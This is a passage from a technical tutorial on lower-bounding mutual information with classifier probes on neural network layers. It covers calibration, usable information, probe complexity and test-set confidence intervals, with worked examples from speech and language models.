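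The temperature has to be fitted on a calibration set separate from the training and test sets. An overconfident probe looks accurate on the training set, so a temperature fitted there will leave most of the overconfidence in place. Fitting it on the test set would use the test labels to choose q and make the bound slightly too high.

One of Barber and Agakov's examples amounts to recalibration. Several mobile phone users each send one bit to a base station at the same time, and the station receives the sum of their signals plus noise. To decode each bit, the station applies a logistic function to a linear function of what it received, exactly as a two-class linear probe would. They compared a standard decoder, which inverts the mixing of the signals, with one that keeps the same directions but optimises the scale and offset for each user. The optimised decoder gave a higher bound on the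 mutual information. Their plot omits a few results with negative bounds.

A single confident mistake can dominate the average loss, and a probability of exactly zero for the true class makes the loss infinite. Mixing the probe's output with 1% of a uniform distribution prevents this. For two classes, it limits the loss on any example to 7.6 bits, and it raises the average loss by at most 0.015 bits.

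*Flexible vs QDA trainer* also recommends computing the bound with several probes and keeping the highest value. Each expected bound is valid, so the highest is too. But estimates from a finite test set are noisy, and picking the maximum favours probes that scored well by chance. Choosing the probe on the calibration data and computing its bound once on the test data avoids this bias.

### Theorems relating the estimate to accuracy and margin

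Choi and colleagues prove two results about the quantity H(Y) minus cross-entropy, which they treat as an estimate Î of the mutual information. Their Theorem 2 limits how far this estimate can vary when the accuracy is known. Let a be the accuracy and let ε be the smallest probability that the probe ever gives to a true label. Then, in bits,

H(Y) − a log2 C + (1 − a) log2 ε < Î < H(Y) − (1 − a)

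The proof has two cases, right guesses and wrong ones. When the guess is right, the true class has the highest probability, which lies between 1/C and 1. When the guess is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the true class, so the true class has between ε and one half. Averaging the logarithms of these bounds gives the theorem.

With two balanced classes, 90% accuracy and an ε of 0.001, the estimate can range from −0.90 to 0.90 bits. A probe comes close to the upper end if it gives the true class a probability near 1 on 90% of examples and just under one half on the other 10%. Although this probe is uncalibrated, its cross-entropy bound is much higher than its accuracy bound.

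The upper limit of 0.90 bits applies only to the probe's estimate, so the true I(Y;Z) may still be the full 1 bit.

Theorem 1 applies to two balanced classes that a linear boundary can separate perfectly, so the true mutual information is H(Y) = ln 2 nats. Suppose some linear function f(z) = w·z + b is above 0 for every example of one class and below −d for every example of the other. Then, by the theorem, the linear probe's estimate is off by less than e^(−d) nats, so a larger margin d gives a tighter bound on the error.

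The printed proof appears to contain a mistake. It starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a different lower bound on mutual information that holds for any function T of label and representation:

I(Y;Z) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_indep[e^T]

The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs that combine each representation with an independently drawn label. Choi and colleagues set T equal to the probe's raw score for the label. One step of their proof requires the average of e^T over real pairs to be no larger than e raised to the average of T. But the exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of e^T is at least as large as e raised to the average of T. The two are equal only if the true class gets the same score on every example. If the score is 1 on half the examples and 11 on the other half, the estimate in the proof is off by about 4.3 nats, whereas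 the theorem allows an error of at most 1.

For the softmax loss that probes actually use, the result follows in a few lines. The paper's choice of weights gives one class the score f(z) and the other the score −f(z) − d. The score of the true class is then always above 0 and the score of the wrong class is always below −d, so they differ by some amount g greater than d. With two classes, the cross-entropy on an example is ln(1 + e^(−g)), which is less than ln(1 + e^(−d)). Since the labels are fully determined by the representation, H(Y|Z) is zero and the cross-entropy is the whole error. Hence

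0 ≤ I(Y;Z) − Î < ln(1 + e^(−d)) < e^(−d)

A probe that minimises the expected cross-entropy does at least as well as one with these weights. For d = 3 the error is below 0.049 nats, or 0.07 bits. If T is ln[q(y|z)/p(y)] instead of the raw score, the second average in the Donsker–Varadhan formula is exactly 1. Its logarithm is then zero, so the formula reduces to the cross-entropy bound.

Choi and colleagues propose the margin d as a measure of how good a representation is, but d depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying w and b by 10 multiplies d by 10 and shrinks the guaranteed error from e^(−d) to e^(−10d), although the representation has not changed. For any separable classes with a positive margin, large enough weights bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. A measure of the representation alone would have to divide d by the length of w, which gives the width of the empty strip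 between the classes. That width still doubles if all the activations double, so comparing it between layers or checkpoints requires a common scale for the activations.

The theorem also assumes that the classes are separable in the whole population, not just in the training set. With 768 activations and a few hundred examples, a linear boundary can usually separate even random labels. Minimising the training loss with no weight penalty then makes the weights grow without limit, and the probe's predictions on new examples become extremely confident but are often wrong.

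### Does probe loss only reflect how variable the label is?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, investigate how far ahead language models plan. They measure mutual information between compressed versions of the models' internal states and argue against using probes, partly because a probe's loss depends on how variable its target is. They illustrate this with a variable X that has an entropy of 3.32 bits and two targets. Target Y1 is always 0. Target Y2 equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that reads X predicts Y1 perfectly and often fails on Y2, yet X contains no information about Y1 and 1.66 bits about Y2. (They describe X as uniform on the interval from 0 to 10, but these values require ten equally likely values, none of them 0. If X were continuous, the information about Y2 would be infinite.)

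The objection applies to raw loss and accuracy, but not to H(Y) minus the loss. For Y1, the entropy and the loss are both zero, so the difference is 0 bits. For Y2, the entropy is 2.66 bits. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor that knows X has a loss of 1 bit, because Y2 is equally likely to be 0 or X. The difference is 1.66 bits, which is the correct mutual information.

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) had already given this reason for the subtraction in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*. They define usable information as H(Y) minus the cross-entropy of a trained decoder on test data. They point out that H(Y) is small when the label hardly varies, so a low loss has to be compared with H(Y).

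Even after the subtraction, the gap between the bound and the true mutual information can differ between labels. A probe for a label with fifty classes needs more parameters than a probe for one with two, so with the same amount of data its bound will probably fall further below the true value.

### Continuous targets

Some properties are numbers, such as the position of an object or the speed of a moving body. A linear probe for a number is a linear regression, and its usual score is R squared, the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains. If the target has a Gaussian distribution, the score converts to bits:

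I(Y;Z) ≥ −0.5 log2(1 − R²)

The formula is the Barber–Agakov bound for a probe that predicts a Gaussian distribution around its best guess. A Gaussian target with variance v has differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy, of 0.5 log2(2πe v). The probe's mean squared error is (1 − R²)v, and its cross-entropy is lowest when its predicted variance equals this error, which gives 0.5 log2(2πe(1 − R²)v). Subtracting this from the target's entropy leaves −0.5 log2(1 − R²).

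An R squared of 0.75 gives 1 bit, 0.9 gives 1.66 bits and 0.99 gives 3.32 bits. Each additional bit requires cutting the unexplained variance to a quarter. The number of bits has no upper limit, because a continuous target can contain unlimited information. R squared must be computed on new examples as one minus the ratio of squared error to variance, because the squared correlation between prediction and target is unaffected by errors of scale and offset.

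Only the target has to be Gaussian. The representation may have any distribution, and its relationship to the target may take any form. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (2014) likewise derives a lower bound from the ordinary correlation coefficient when one variable is normal. The formula can fail for other targets because it assumes the differential entropy of a Gaussian, which is the highest of any distribution with the same variance. If the target takes only the values −1 and 1, an R squared of 0.99 would give 3.32 bits, but such a target cannot contain more than 1 bit. For a uniform target, the formula overstates the entropy by 0.25 bits, so an R squared of 0.75 guarantees 0.75 bits instead of 1.

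*Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) corrects an earlier paper that derived such a bound from the covariances alone. It shows that a useful bound also requires the distributions of the individual variables, and suggests replacing the values with their ranks to make those distributions uniform. For a probe, one can similarly replace each target value with the value at the same rank in a Gaussian distribution, then fit the regression to the result. If the target has no ties, the replacement is reversible, so it leaves I(Y;Z) unchanged.

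Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also object that one published measure of usable information for regression depends on the target's units. The measure equals the target's variance multiplied by R squared, so expressing a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies it by a million. In their example, the target is the sum of a Gaussian variable and noise, each with variance 1, so R squared is 0.5 and the measure is 1. Multiplying the target by a number a changes the measure to a², although the information is the same.

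This happens because the probe's predicted variance is fixed in advance. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) lets the probe choose its variance and proves that adding a second set of inputs to a first then adds 0.5 log2[(1 − R²_before)/(1 − R²_after)] bits of information. If the first set is empty, this becomes −0.5 log2(1 − R²), which does not depend on units. In the example, it gives 0.5 bits for every a, which is the true mutual information. The expression is a valid measure of usable information for any target distribution, but it is a lower bound on I(Y;Z) only when the target is Gaussian.

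Ghorbani studied networks that generate human movement by gradually removing noise. A fifth of the way through this process, a linear probe on one network predicted the balance of the finished movement with an R squared of 0.838, which corresponds to 1.31 bits if the balance measure is Gaussian. The same gain in R squared adds more bits when it starts from a higher value. A rise of 0.08 adds 0.13 bits when it starts from 0.50 and 1.16 bits when it starts from 0.90.

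### Phonemes in noisy speech

In *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement*, Han, Lee and Lee (2026) use the cross-entropy bound to measure how well speech models preserve phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, in noisy recordings. They added background noise to the recordings at seven levels and trained a probe to predict the phoneme from each layer's activations in three networks trained on unlabelled speech (HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2). They tested the probe on recordings and noises that were not in the training set. H(Y) minus the probe's cross-entropy gave a lower bound on the mutual information for each layer and noise level.

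The bound was highest in the upper layers, between the ninth and the eleventh, and it fell in every layer as the noise increased. Layer 11 of WavLM scored 3.57, compared with 1.05 for a spectrogram, which lists the strength of each frequency at one moment. The paper does not give a unit for these values. If they are in nats, 3.57 is 5.15 bits. Part of the difference may be real information, since a layer's activations at one moment also depend on the surrounding speech. Han and colleagues call the probe linear when they derive the bound, but they probed the layers with a three-layer network, so the values may be higher than a linear probe would have given.

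Han and colleagues then used the bound as a training objective. Systems that clean up noisy speech often take a weighted sum of a speech model's layers as an extra input. Han and colleagues chose the weights that maximised the bound, as Barber and Agakov had done with their encoders. This changes the representation, so it can change I(Y;Z) itself. Compared with weights trained only to reproduce the clean sound, these weights raised the bound for HuBERT from 3.30 to 3.49. They also lowered the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong in the cleaned recordings, from 6.63% to 6.09%. With wav2vec 2, the bound rose from 3.08 to 3.32, but the word error rate also rose, from 6.25% to 6.49%.

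## Choosing how powerful the probe should be

Replacing a linear probe with a small neural network often raises the measured information, even though the representation is the same. In the earlier example of two numbers whose label depends on whether they match, a linear probe gives 0 bits and a network with two hidden units can give 1 bit. Researchers disagree about which figure to report. A stronger probe gives a tighter bound on I(Y;Z), so it is better for testing whether the information is present at all. A linear probe measures how accessible the information is, so its failure can also be a meaningful result.

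### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex, because the probe with the lowest expected cross-entropy gives the tightest bound on I(Y;Z). Other researchers had worried that a complex probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe that has learned the task well enough to label new examples can only do so if the information is in the representation.

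They accept the awkward consequence of their argument that a language model's vectors contain as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself does. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for every such model. That result would measure how fully context determines a word's part of speech, which is a property of the language.

Their own experiment shows that real probes are not perfect. They probed a multilingual version of BERT, a widely studied language model, for parts of speech in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep networks as probes and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. For comparison, they probed fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, where the tags have 3.61 bits of entropy, the estimates were 3.38 bits for BERT and 3.22 for fastText. In Turkish, they were 2.67 for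 BERT and 2.80 for fastText.

If BERT's vectors are all different, BERT has at least as much information as fastText, because each BERT vector identifies its word and the word determines the fastText vector. The Turkish estimate was nevertheless higher for fastText, so apart from sampling error, the probe on BERT must have missed at least 0.13 bits. The estimate for BERT was higher in only five of the eleven languages. Even the best of 50 deep networks may therefore be too imprecise to rank two representations that differ by a tenth of a bit.

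Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should find a rigorous measure of how easily a decoder can extract the information. They point out that counting the probe's layers would not be enough, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if that layer is wide enough.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of the decoder into the definition of information. Let V be a family of decoders, such as all linear softmax classifiers. Then

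H_V(Y|Z) = inf E[−log2 q(Y|Z)], over all q in V

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

The infimum, inf, is the lowest expected cross-entropy that decoders in the family V can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders in V that ignore Z. H_V(Y) minus the infimum is the usable information, I_V(Z→Y), also called V-information.

The definition requires that V include decoders that ignore Z. A linear softmax probe meets this requirement because, with its weights set to zero, its constants can still match the class frequencies. H_V(Y) is then the ordinary label entropy H(Y), and the usable information is H(Y) minus the cross-entropy of the best linear probe. It lies between zero and I(Y;Z). Adding decoders to the family can raise it but not lower it, and a family that contains every possible decoder gives I(Y;Z). *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*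 (2026) notes that the usable information Z offers for predicting Y generally differs from the usable information Y offers for predicting Z.

Processing can increase usable information, but never mutual information. If the two numbers in the earlier example are z1 and z2, a network layer could compute max(0, z1 + z2) and max(0, −z1 − z2). Its output is (2, 0) when both numbers are +1, (0, 2) when both are −1, and (0, 0) when they differ. The two outputs add up to 2 for a match and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe can now separate the classes. The linearly usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1 bit, while I(Y;Z) has stayed at 1 bit. The layer has even lost half a bit of information about its input, because when the numbers differ, its output no longer shows which one was negative.

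A purely linear layer cannot increase the information available to a linear probe. A linear probe on the layer's output computes a linear function of the layer's input, and a probe on that input could have computed the same function. So when linearly usable information rises from one layer to the next, the increase must come from the nonlinear part of the computation.

Xu and colleagues give encryption as an example. If a reader with unlimited computing power can convert an encrypted message into its plain text and back, the two have the same mutual information with any label. But for a reader with realistic computing power, the encrypted text contains almost no usable information until someone decrypts it. Ghorbani found a milder case in Wan 2.1, a network that generates videos. Earlier work had reported that a linear probe on the compressed video could not distinguish physically plausible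 clips from implausible ones. Ghorbani first used a fixed, untrained formula to calculate how much each small region changed from frame to frame. A linear probe on the result then picked the plausible clip from a pair 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Usable information can also distinguish cases that mutual information cannot. Xu and colleagues made videos of digits moving completely predictably, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. But the information usable by one image-predicting network fell, somewhat irregularly, as the frames got further apart. They used these values to recover the order of frames up to about eight steps apart.

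The result applies only to the chosen family of probes. Xu and colleagues tested representations that other researchers had trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one type of network. On three datasets, the training hid the attribute from that type, but other types could still extract it.

The choice of probe family can even reverse a comparison. At each step, Ghorbani's networks for human movement compute an estimate of the finished movement from their internal layers and the current noisy input. The linear probe described earlier predicted balance from one of these layers with an R squared of 0.84, while a linear probe on the estimate at the same step reached only 0.72. The layer therefore seemed to contain information that was missing from the estimate. With more flexible probes, all tuned in the same way, the layer reached 0.86 and the estimate 0.89, and combining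 the two gave no improvement. The only exception was the speed at which jumping bodies fall, for which the layers added about 0.08 to the R squared.

The definition extends to measuring what one representation adds to another. The usable information that Z adds to a baseline B is H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,Z), which requires one probe on B and one on B and Z together. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes how Hewitt and colleagues used this in 2021 to measure what the deeper layers of language models add to fixed word embeddings. Probing a deeper layer alone penalises it for losing information about the word's identity, even if it has gained information from the context. The combined probe removes that penalty, and the deeper layers turned out to add more than separate comparisons had suggested.

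Restricting the family of probes also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the likely error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and grows with the complexity of the family. Their guarantee applies to estimates that fit and score the probe on the same examples. These estimates tend to be too high, so a lower bound still requires scoring the probe on new examples.

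### Matching the probe to the network's next component

Neither definition determines which family to use. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), Pimentel, Valvoda, Cotterell and Niklas Stoehr proposed that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the representation, because that form limits how much the component could extract. The last step of a language model is usually a linear map followed by softmax, so a linear probe suits the final layer. Earlier layers feed into other components, so they need other probes.

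They applied the principle to attention heads, which let a language model combine information from different words. A head multiplies each word's vector by two matrices, one for each side of a comparison. It scores every pair of words by the dot product of the resulting vectors, then turns the scores into weights with softmax. They froze BERT and trained new matrices of this form to predict each sentence's syntax tree, which links every word to the word it depends on. The probe's probability for a tree is the product of the weights along its links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

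They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. The probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from BERT's seventh layer. It extracted 27.7 bits from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, two related models, and far less from an untrained network with BERT's structure. When the researchers forced the two matrices to be equal, as some earlier probes had in effect done, the best result fell to 23 bits. The percentage is less certain than the number of bits extracted, because the total of 31.2 is an estimate from a neural network and may be off.

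This measures what a head could extract, an upper limit on what the existing heads do extract. When the researchers put BERT's own attention weights into the tree formula, none of the heads produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads each use part of the information or don't use it at all.

### Three probes on one speech model

Choi and colleagues keep I(Y;Z) as the target and treat a weak probe as a poor estimator of it. For a linear probe, they calculate the same number as Xu and colleagues, H(Y) minus the cross-entropy. If it is 0.5 bits, Xu and colleagues would call that the linearly usable information, while Choi and colleagues would call it an underestimate of I(Y;Z). Usable information can be compared between layers or checkpoints only if the decoder family stays the same, whereas any probe at any layer can provide a lower bound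 on I(Y;Z).

Choi and colleagues used the smallest version of XLS-R, a speech model trained on unlabelled recordings in many languages. This version has 24 layers and 300 million parameters. The test data came from 116.5 hours of speech in six languages. They cut out the audio for each word or phoneme, ran it through the model and averaged the activations over time. They dropped clips longer than two seconds, words with fewer than 200 examples and phonemes with fewer than 1,000, which left 76 words and 99 phonemes. The probe's task was to name the word or phoneme.

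They compared three decoders. The first was a linear probe. The second was a network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which they tried only for words and only on layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 23. The third and largest was the rest of XLS-R itself. With this decoder, measuring the information in layer 6, for example, means freezing everything up to layer 6 and training all the later layers, plus a linear classifier at the end, to predict the word.

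Training the later layers in this way is normally called fine-tuning. It counts as a probe of layer 6 because the activations of layer 6 do not change, so it estimates the same I(Y;Z) as a linear probe on layer 6. The later layers serve as a large decoder whose starting weights come from the model. If the training also changed layer 6 or any earlier layer, the result would describe a different representation.

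For words, fine-tuning gave the highest estimates, followed by the 1,000-unit network and then the linear probe. Fine-tuning also gave higher estimates than the linear probe for phonemes. Choi and colleagues expected this order from the sizes of the decoders. Part of the difference may instead come from averaging. If the fine-tuned layers received the whole sequence of activations and the averaging came afterwards, they had access to information that averaging removes from the linear probe's input.

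#### The peak in the middle layers

For words, the linear estimate rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. As in ResNet-50, a rise with depth does not violate the data processing inequality, because it can come from a shrinking gap between the estimate and the true mutual information. Up to the middle of the network, each layer makes the words easier to separate linearly, and this outweighs any information the layer loses. In the later layers the gap widens. Fine-tuning still recovered information about the words there that the linear probe missed, so most of the fall in the estimate probably reflects a change in how that information is encoded. One likely reason is that the last layers are adapted to XLS-R's training task of identifying hidden stretches of sound, which does not involve words.

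With fine-tuning, a decoder that starts at layer 6 can compute anything that one starting at layer 12 can, by leaving the layers in between at their original weights. Given unlimited data and perfect training, the fine-tuning estimate could therefore never rise with depth, and it could fall even if the true information stayed level. The estimate dropped steeply near the end of XLS-R, where little was left to train beyond a linear classifier. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking decoder, so the drop is not evidence that the network discards information about words.

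Linear probes on language models often work best in the middle layers too. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probes for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at the 15th layer. They consider this pattern an open problem because the existing theory of why representations become linear covers only the final layer, where they feed into the model's softmax.

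#### Why phonemes gave a different curve

For phonemes, the linear estimate did not fall in the later layers. Choi and colleagues suspect that the phoneme task was easier. To test this, they raised the minimum number of examples per word, which left fewer, more common words. The peak in the middle then faded. Under fine-tuning, the estimate as a share of H(Y) hardly changed.

The amount of data per class could explain the result just as well as difficulty does. Raising the minimum also gives the probe more training examples for each remaining word, and the phoneme task, which had more classes than the word task, already had a minimum of 1,000 examples per class. The paper also describes the curves inconsistently, calling the phoneme estimates nondecreasing with depth and the estimates for the easier word tasks nonincreasing.

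Other speech models also show a peak for phonemes. *InsideSSL* (2026) used linear probes to measure how accessible different properties of speech are, and found phonemes most readable in the intermediate layers. Choi and colleagues ran each phoneme through the model as a separate clip, whereas the studies they modelled their tasks on used whole utterances. Both the choice of model and the lack of surrounding speech could change the shape of the curve.

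*Revisiting Self-supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective* (Liu, Yeh and Glass, 2024) also estimates mutual information with linear probes, but interprets the result as a measure of how accessible the information is. Under that interpretation, the peak for words in XLS-R is a real property of the middle layers, whereas Choi and colleagues see it as an error that a better probe would reduce.

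#### Where accuracy and information disagreed

In the early layers, fine-tuning was slightly less accurate than the linear probe at naming words, but its estimate of the information was higher. This can happen if a decoder makes a few more mistakes but is less confident when it is wrong. The training procedure may have contributed, because Choi and colleagues stopped training when the information estimate on validation data was best, regardless of accuracy.

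### Naming the question, then the decoder

The dispute over strong probes is partly about what a positive result means. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can produce a positive result through its own power. A positive result on new examples still proves that the information is present, but it may reveal little about the network, because the same probe might have done as well on the raw input.

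The paper proposes that a family of nonlinear probes should give the same result after any affine change of the activations' coordinates (an invertible linear map plus a shift), because two networks can perform the same computation with coordinates that differ in this way. Linear probes and polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this requirement. Penalizing large weights breaks it, because the result then depends on the scale of the activations.

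*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows how easily the two questions become confused. The paper studies networks that predict properties of molecules and materials. It uses linear regression to remove a material's chemical composition from the representations, then probes what is left for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe had an R squared of about −0.003, while boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, reached between 0.68 and 0.95. The paper calls the higher figures inflated and recommends linear probes. But the regression had removed only the part of the representation that was linear in composition, so information about mass remained. The trees detected that information, while the linear probe's result showed that no linear decoder could use it.

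A claim that information is absent needs a stronger probe for the same reason. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examines how CLIP, a network that matches images with text, represents spatial relations. A linear probe scored 0.045 at layer 2, compared with 0.359 for a linear probe given only a list of the words in the text. A probe with two hidden layers scored 0.214 at layer 2, so the linear probe had missed much of the information there. No layer reached 0.359 with either probe, and the paper concludes that the later layers lose the relation instead of storing it in a nonlinear form. That conclusion is plausible but rests on one size of network and, in this comparison, one random seed. The larger probe also did worse than the linear one on the word lists, so a more flexible probe is not always a stronger one.

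*The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) made a similar check on DINOv3-base, an image network. A linear probe had larger errors on high-intensity examples than on moderate ones, and so did probes built from a two-layer network and a small transformer. This makes it less likely that the errors grew because the linear probe was too weak, but does not rule this out.

A practical rule is to state the question before choosing the decoder family, and to name both in the result:

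- If the question is how accessible the information is, use a linear probe throughout and report linearly usable information.
- If the question is what a particular component could extract, give the probe that component's form.
- If the claim is that information is present or absent, report a linear probe and a stronger one together, scored on the same new examples. Use the better of the two, chosen on separate data, as the bound on I(Y;Z). If both results are near zero, say that these two decoders found nothing, since another might.

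## Fitting the probe and stating the uncertainty

The two bounds hold for a probe's expected performance on new examples, but a researcher can only measure its performance on a sample. To get a valid bound in bits, the researcher has to leave the test labels unused until the probe is final, and then account for sampling error in the test set.

### The procedure for one layer of one checkpoint

1. Fix the label distribution. Decide which inputs the result should describe and how common each class should be. Drawing the classes in equal proportions makes H(Y) exactly log2 C, though the result then describes a balanced population instead of the natural one.
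2. Split the data into training, validation and test sets by source, not by row. A source is whatever makes examples resemble each other, such as a document, a speaker or a patient.
3. Standardise each activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, using the training set to calculate both. Otherwise a penalty on large weights affects activations differently depending on their scale.
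4. Fit the probe on the training set with several strengths of penalty.
5. Keep the probe with the lowest cross-entropy, not the highest accuracy, on the validation set.
6. Calibrate this probe with a single temperature, also fitted on the validation set.
7. Freeze everything and score the test set once.

The source in step 2 can be a single word. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. Each task had about 800 examples but only 405 to 757 different words. If "cat" appeared in both training and test examples, a probe could memorise that "cat" ends in "t" without learning anything general about how the model represents spelling. Acharya and colleagues therefore kept all examples of a word on the same side of the split. They acknowledge that information can still leak, because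 language models divide long words into pieces, and the last piece of a test word may also occur in a training word.

Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, followed nearly the same procedure on networks trained on brain and heart recordings. They wanted to know how much these networks reveal about where or how a recording was made, since a diagnostic system could use that as a shortcut. They tried five penalty strengths for each probe, and fixed all 55 chosen probes before computing any test predictions. For one probe, the fitted temperature reached the highest value they allowed, 20, which flattened its predictions almost completely. That probe scored −0.002 bits on the test set, and they reported the score without widening the temperature range and refitting.

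One of their results is an example of a full report. The probe predicted which of three electrical reference points a brain recording used. Every recording appeared once with each reference point, so H(Y) was exactly log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The probe was 93.3% accurate and scored 1.31 bits per example, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 1.38. The bound computed from its accuracy is 1.16 bits.

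### Why training accuracy is worthless

A two-class linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 free parameters. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways a flat boundary can divide N points in d dimensions into two classes:

2 Σ_{k=0}^{d} (N−1 choose k)

The points must be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. When N is at most d + 1, a linear probe can fit all 2^N possible labellings. A probe on 4,096 activations can therefore perfectly fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, even one chosen by coin flips. Converting its training accuracy on coin-flip labels to mutual information would give a full bit, when the true amount is zero. With 8,194 examples, the probe can still fit exactly half of all labellings.

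Larger training sets reduce the problem slowly. If a researcher fits coin-flip labels by least squares, the expected training accuracy is roughly Φ(√(r/(1 − r))), where r is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the same probe, the formula gives about 80% with 10,000 examples and still 58% with 100,000.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, derive a limit in the other direction. They assume that the labels are independent fair coin flips about which the network contains no information, and that the probe's trainable parameters can store at most P bits. The expected training accuracy on N examples is then at most

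1/2 + √((ln 2 / 2) · P/N)

The probe stores everything it has learned about the labels in its parameters, so its predictions can share at most P bits of information with the labels. Applying Fano's inequality to each example and averaging turns this into an upper bound on accuracy. Pinsker's inequality, which relates divergence to differences in probability, then gives the square root in that bound.

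The two results agree. At 16 bits per parameter, the 4,097 parameters can store 65,552 bits. With 4,097 examples, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't exclude any accuracy. It falls to 98% with 100,000 examples and 65% with a million. Cover's count can give a tighter limit, because the probe's predictions must be one of the labellings that a flat boundary can produce. For 100,000 points, identifying one of these labellings takes about 24,700 bits, and using that figure for P lowers the limit from 98% to 79%.

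High training accuracy implies that the network contains information about the labels only when N is much larger than P. Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion, but their logic puzzles had 20,000 training examples, and on their 7-billion-parameter models the probe's weights for a single class take up 57,344 bits at 16 bits each, so the limit is again above 100%. Their reported accuracies don't depend on this argument, because they come from separate test examples.

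### From a test score to a valid bound

Suppose a ten-class probe labels 85% of 2,000 independent test cases correctly, and the classes are balanced. The accuracy bound is 2.24 bits if 85% is the probe's true accuracy, but the test set may have been a lucky one. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true accuracy is no lower than the observed accuracy minus

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

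where n is the number of test cases. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is 2.7 percentage points. Converting the lower limit of 82.3% gives 2.09 bits.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable outcomes possible, so it is conservative. An exact binomial calculation gives a lower limit of 83.6%, or 2.16 bits.

Hoeffding's inequality also works for cross-entropy, provided the loss has a maximum. The mixing described earlier supplies one, here with the label distribution in place of the uniform one:

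q_λ(y|z) = (1 − λ) q(y|z) + λ p(y)

Setting λ = 0.01 with ten balanced classes keeps every probability at or above 0.001, so no loss exceeds 9.97 bits. It again raises the loss by at most 0.015 bits, or −log2(1 − λ) in general. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) gives the two-sided confidence interval for any loss between zero and a known maximum. The one-sided margin is the margin for accuracy multiplied by the range of the loss.

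For 2,000 cases the margin is 0.27 bits. If the mixed probe's average test loss is 0.80 bits, the estimate is 3.32 − 0.80 = 2.52 bits and the lower limit is 2.52 − 0.27 = 2.25 bits. Choosing λ = 0.05 would reduce the margin to 0.21 bits but could raise the loss by as much as 0.07 bits, so the sum of loss and margin hardly changes.

Most of that margin again allows for extreme variability in the losses. An empirical Bernstein inequality uses their measured variance instead. If the standard deviation is 1 bit, the margin shrinks to about 0.10 bits and the lower limit rises to 2.42.

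With a small test set, accuracy may give the better guarantee. If the same two scores came from 200 cases, the Hoeffding limits would be 1.78 bits from accuracy and 1.66 bits from cross-entropy.

These limits don't need to allow for the randomness of the training set, because the bounds hold for any fixed probe, even a badly trained one. But they assume that the test cases are independent, that H(Y) is known, and that nobody used the test set to choose the probe or the layer.

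### When test cases are not independent

Mussabayeva and colleagues measured how much the first assumption matters. In one of their datasets, each trial was a short stretch of brain recording, labeled by which of three experiments it came from. The test set had 15,312 trials from only four people.

They calculated intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the old one, with replacement, and recomputes the score. Resampling individual trials gave intervals 14 to 31 times narrower than resampling people and keeping each person's trials together. With the narrower intervals, 27 of the 28 pairs of models appeared to differ, compared with 9 when they resampled people. The BIOT network scored 0.41 bits, with an interval of 0.39 to 0.43 when they resampled trials and −0.33 to 0.93 when they resampled people. One participant's trials averaged −0.65 bits.

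A standard formula from survey sampling explains why the factor is so large. If each source contributes m examples whose scores have correlation ρ, the correct interval is wider than the naive one by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is about 3,800, so even a correlation of 0.06 widens the interval fifteenfold. In a second dataset, 1,487 heart recordings came from 1,324 patients, and the choice changed the width by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5.

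Even the wider intervals for the brain recordings may be too narrow, because resampling four people with replacement gives only 35 distinct samples, ignoring order. Mussabayeva and colleagues therefore also left out one person at a time, which moved BIOT's score between 0.15 and 0.72 bits. Hoeffding's inequality with four independent people would put the lower limit on accuracy 61 percentage points below the observed value, and more trials from the same four people would not narrow that gap.

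The same applies to text, where words from one document share a topic and an author. A test set of 50,000 words from 200 documents therefore has 200 independent units. A researcher can resample whole documents, or compute one average per document and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the averages. Averaging by document gives short and long documents equal weight, so the result describes a different population.

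### Uncertainty in the label entropy

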